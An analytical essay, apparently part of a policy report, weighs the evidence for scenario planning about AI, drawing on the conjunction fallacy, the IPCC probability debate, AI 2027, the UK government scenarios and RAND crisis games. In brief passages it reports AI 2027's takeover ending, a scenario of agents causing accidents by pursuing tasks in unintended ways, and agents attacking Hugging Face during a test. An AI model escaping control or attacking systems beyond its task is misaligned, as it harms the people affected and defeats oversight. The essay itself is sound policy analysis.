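The evidence for scenario planning is too weak to support the "proven advantages" that Chermack and colleagues describe. Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence that it counters bias mixed. *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of the scenario evaluation literature by Lempert, Hallsworth and colleagues for the European Environment Agency, found little research on whether scenarios influence policy. In 2023 Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette published a review of earlier reviews in the journal *Futures*, aiming to classify the types of scenario planning and their effectiveness. The term covers everything from a one-day workshop to thousands of computer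 runs, so a good result for one version is little evidence that another works.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

Psychologists raise the more basic objection that scenarios may distort the judgements they are supposed to improve. People often find a story more believable when it has more detail, even though added detail can never make it more probable.

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent, and the second's was 0.47 per cent. The second estimate should not have been higher, because an invasion was only one of many possible causes of a suspension, but mentioning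 it gave the forecasters a reason for relations to break down. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the *conjunction fallacy*.

A scenario about AI can have the same effect. "Attackers use Kestrel to cause a blackout" covers every possible attacker. "A rival state steals Kestrel, fears that it is losing the race and uses it to cause a blackout" covers far fewer cases, but a minister may find it easier to believe.

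In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reports a related problem with scenario exercises. After experts worked through detailed possible futures for Canada and Japan, they judged each future more likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100 per cent. The open-minded experts, who generally forecast better, were the most susceptible. They could imagine how almost anything might happen, and they didn't lower the probability of one future when they raised that of another.

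Scenario writers reply that they aren't estimating probabilities. Abdelwahed and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one that can happen, whether or not it is likely. Herman Kahn, who helped to introduce the term at RAND, said that his group chose the word "scenario" to make the idea less glamorous, and that some scenarios are not meant to reflect the real world, according to The Honest Broker's *Hits and Misses* (2025). On this view, a scenario is useful if it prepares people for something they would otherwise have neglected. Shell's planners had worked through a disruption of oil supplies before the embargo of 1973, so its managers knew roughly what to do. (Shell is also the example that advocates always choose, and an unknown number of companies prepared for shocks that never came.)

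Even if writers mean a scenario in the way the reply describes, readers may take it differently. In the port experiment, experts who spent a morning with one scenario shifted their advice about the next 30 years of investment towards projects that suited it, but experts who had seen several scenarios were no more confident overall. Several contrasting scenarios therefore seem safer than one, although average confidence could stay level even if people now overrated every unusual future.

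People also make the opposite mistake and neglect possibilities that nobody lists. In a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people used a diagram of possible causes to estimate why a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed whole branches, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" by far too little. A minister may likewise overlook the theft of an AI model if no scenario includes it, or overestimate its likelihood after reading a vivid one. A planner can limit both errors by asking for probabilities for every scenario and for "something else", which must total 100 per cent.

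### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Climate researchers have argued for 25 years about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say how likely each was. Its 2001 assessment projected 1.4 to 5.8 degrees of warming by 2100.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers could not use such a range without some idea of which parts were likely. A coastal city would prepare very differently for the two ends. He argued that if experts refused to supply probabilities, users who knew less would make up their own.

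Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observations, while future emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet. They argued that assigning probabilities to such choices would look scientific without being so. They wanted researchers to study the whole range of outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

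Granger Morgan and David Keith returned to the dispute in 2008 and argued that the scenarios themselves invite the conjunction fallacy. They said detailed storylines make a few futures seem too likely and hide the many others that lead to similar emissions. An exact path through a continuous range has practically no chance of happening, so it makes more sense to assign probabilities to intervals, such as emissions between two levels.

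Later events supported Schneider's warning about users. The IPCC's next generation of scenarios included RCP8.5, which had very high emissions. Its designers did not say how likely it was, but many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual", as if it were the most likely future.

The UK Government Office for Science also gives no likelihoods for its AI scenarios, so readers could easily make the mistake of treating all five as equally likely. On that assumption, the chance of top capability would be 40 per cent in the 2023 edition, where two scenarios had it, and 20 per cent in the 2026 edition, where one did. The drop comes only from merging two scenarios and reflects nothing about AI.

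A department would get more use from a probability for a range of scores, such as "capability of 4 or 5 and cooperation of 1 or 2 by 2030", than from a probability for each complete scenario. Six drivers scored from 1 to 5 can combine in 15,625 ways, so the exact scores in even a fairly likely scenario will almost certainly turn out wrong.

Grübler and Nakicenovic's argument applies more strongly to some drivers than to others. Britain can influence whether states cooperate, and publishing a 10 per cent chance of an agreement might discourage the officials trying to negotiate one. Britain has little influence over how capable American and Chinese models become, and forecasters already publish estimates of that. The office could reasonably quote those estimates without giving a probability that states will cooperate.

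How much a department needs probabilities depends on the task. It can find out that its hospitals could not withstand a long cyber campaign without any probabilities, but it needs at least rough ones to decide whether to spend its last £100 million on hospital computers or on retraining workers. A rough range is often enough, as it was for the two ministries that could agree on a staged release of Kestrel.

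Sarma and colleagues lean towards the scenario writers' view. They compare advanced AI to a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also say that planning for harder cases often produces tools that help in easier ones, a claim they base on experience rather than experiments.

Their review also deserves some caution because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the text, though four RAND researchers directed and checked it. The researchers found wrong and invented references in the drafts, verified every citation and saw no systematic tendency for the models' errors to favour one side. The review recommends that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, yet it relies on three leading AI companies' products to summarise the field. It is also not a systematic review, and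 it largely assumes that AI progress will continue, without working out a future in which it stalls.

### One detailed story or several scenarios

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others, tells one story about AI, month by month. An American company automates its own research, Chinese spies steal one of its models, and the two countries race. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down long enough to regain control.

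A story like this can show a planner the order of events and their causes, which a table of scores leaves out. In *AI 2027*, the company uses its most dangerous systems internally before the public can use them, so release rules come too late. The theft happens before the company has secured its models. Officials can ask at each step of the story who would have known and who could have acted.

The story also makes dated claims that can be checked. Its authors did so in August 2026 and found that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace. In the story, an AI system surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the measured pace, that would happen between about June 2027 and January 2028. But they saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as it does in the story, so adjusting the dates would not fix the whole story.

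Nobody can grade the UK scenarios this way because they have few dates and no probabilities. The office also expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, so almost any outcome will resemble some part of them.

The main danger of a single story is that readers mistake it for the expected future. When *AI 2027* appeared, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for the central events, but their median dates were later. The title encouraged readers to treat 2027 as the expected date. Going by the port experiment, readers who spend a day immersed in the story will probably come to favour policies that suit it.

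The story also draws attention away from other dangers. Only a few companies and a thief have its most capable models, so a planner who read nothing else would think hard about espionage and much less about a world like Open Frontier, where criminals download nearly equal models for free. The UK set includes that world and one where progress is slow, but only summarizes the events leading to each. A planner could use the UK set to choose which futures to examine, then write a dated story for one or two of them and test a policy month by month. A second story in which the same policy succeeds for different reasons would help keep the first from seeming inevitable.

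### The 2023 scenarios seen from 2026

The UK's first edition shows how quickly even a spread of scenarios can age. Its authors were looking ahead to 2030, so no one can pass a final verdict on it yet, but several of its assumptions already look wrong or too simple:

| In the 2023 edition | By 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open access goes with cheap models, and control by large companies with expensive ones | Companies such as Moonshot AI publish very large models, while the best closed models stay months ahead |
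| In "AI Disappoints", the best systems are only just moving beyond generative AI | In the new edition's least capable futures, AI writes almost all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity |
| One driver covers both the use of AI and its effect on jobs | The office scores the two separately |
| Each driver has two extreme outcomes | Each driver has a scale from 1 to 5 |

The error about access is the most serious for release policy. By 2026 there were both a few powerful companies and many small open developers, but people using the 2023 framework had to choose one or the other.

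Other parts have held up better. The office kept most of the framework when it revised the set, which suggests that it had chosen the right subjects. One scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", described autonomous agents that cause accidents by pursuing their tasks in unintended ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The scenario's agents ran on open-source models, however, while the real ones belonged to a leading company. A set of five varied scenarios will also resemble some real events by luck, so this match doesn't prove much foresight.

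The update corrected the drivers, but even its lowest capability score corresponds to further progress. A department therefore has no scenario in which progress stops, the same gap as in Sarma and colleagues' review.

Thirty-one months passed between the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the new edition. At METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have grown more than twentyfold in that time. Workshops are too slow and expensive to repeat every few months. Abdelwahed and colleagues therefore propose generating scenarios by computer, so that an analyst can enter new facts and rerun the program.

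The researchers tested their program, Polyscene, on six countries as things stood in January 2021. It could reach war within five events for five of the 15 pairs of countries, including all three pairs that went to war over the next five years. Five pairs picked at random would have included all three only about 2 per cent of the time. However, the researchers built the program after the wars, so hindsight may have influenced their choice of countries and rules. In a second test, on shipping routes, the program found the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea in 2023, but missed the factory stoppages that followed. It also gives no probabilities, and an analyst still has to write the rules for how one event leads to another, which experts dispute in the case of AI.

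### RAND's crisis games

Games also test preparation, by making people respond to a crisis as if it had begun. RAND has run hundreds of these simulations, according to its page *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one game, Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend the government's response.

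A 2026 RAND report with the same main title, *Infinite Potential*, covers 26 games about economic crises, business and civil society, played between April 2025 and May 2026. Most had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players included former government officials, business leaders, AI policy experts and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. Another RAND report covers 26 games in five scenarios, including a cyber surprise and energy crises in Europe and Korea, and a third covers 17 games played in Europe or with European scenarios. The reports overlap in time and partly in subject, so adding their totals could count some games twice.

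Players in nearly all the economic games warned that AI could displace workers faster than unemployment systems and retraining programmes could respond. They expected income tax revenue to shrink just as demand for public spending rose. They also worried that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist governments. Competition with China created a dilemma, because adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home, but slowing down could mean losing economic and strategic ground.

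The designers chose the crisis and the players only responded to it, so 26 games provide no more evidence than one that such a crisis is likely. Agreement among the groups is also weaker evidence than agreement among 26 separate studies, since groups that receive similar scenarios from the same designers will tend to notice the same problems. RAND used an AI tool to combine the notes from the games, which may have hidden disagreements between groups, although researchers reviewed the results.

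The games are better evidence about missing preparations, because officials can check for many of these gaps without knowing how likely the crisis is. If players need emergency payments within a week, lawyers can look up whether any agency may make them without new legislation. If players ask for an independent assessment of a dangerous model, the government can count how many of its employees could carry one out. RAND's recommendations include emergency spending powers that take effect when job losses cross a set threshold, a trigger of the kind described in the previous section.

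To learn whether a new power would help, a government could give several teams the same crisis and let only half of them use the power. With enough teams, the difference in how well the two groups coped would measure the power's value within the game. Playing 26 games under the same rules cannot measure that value.
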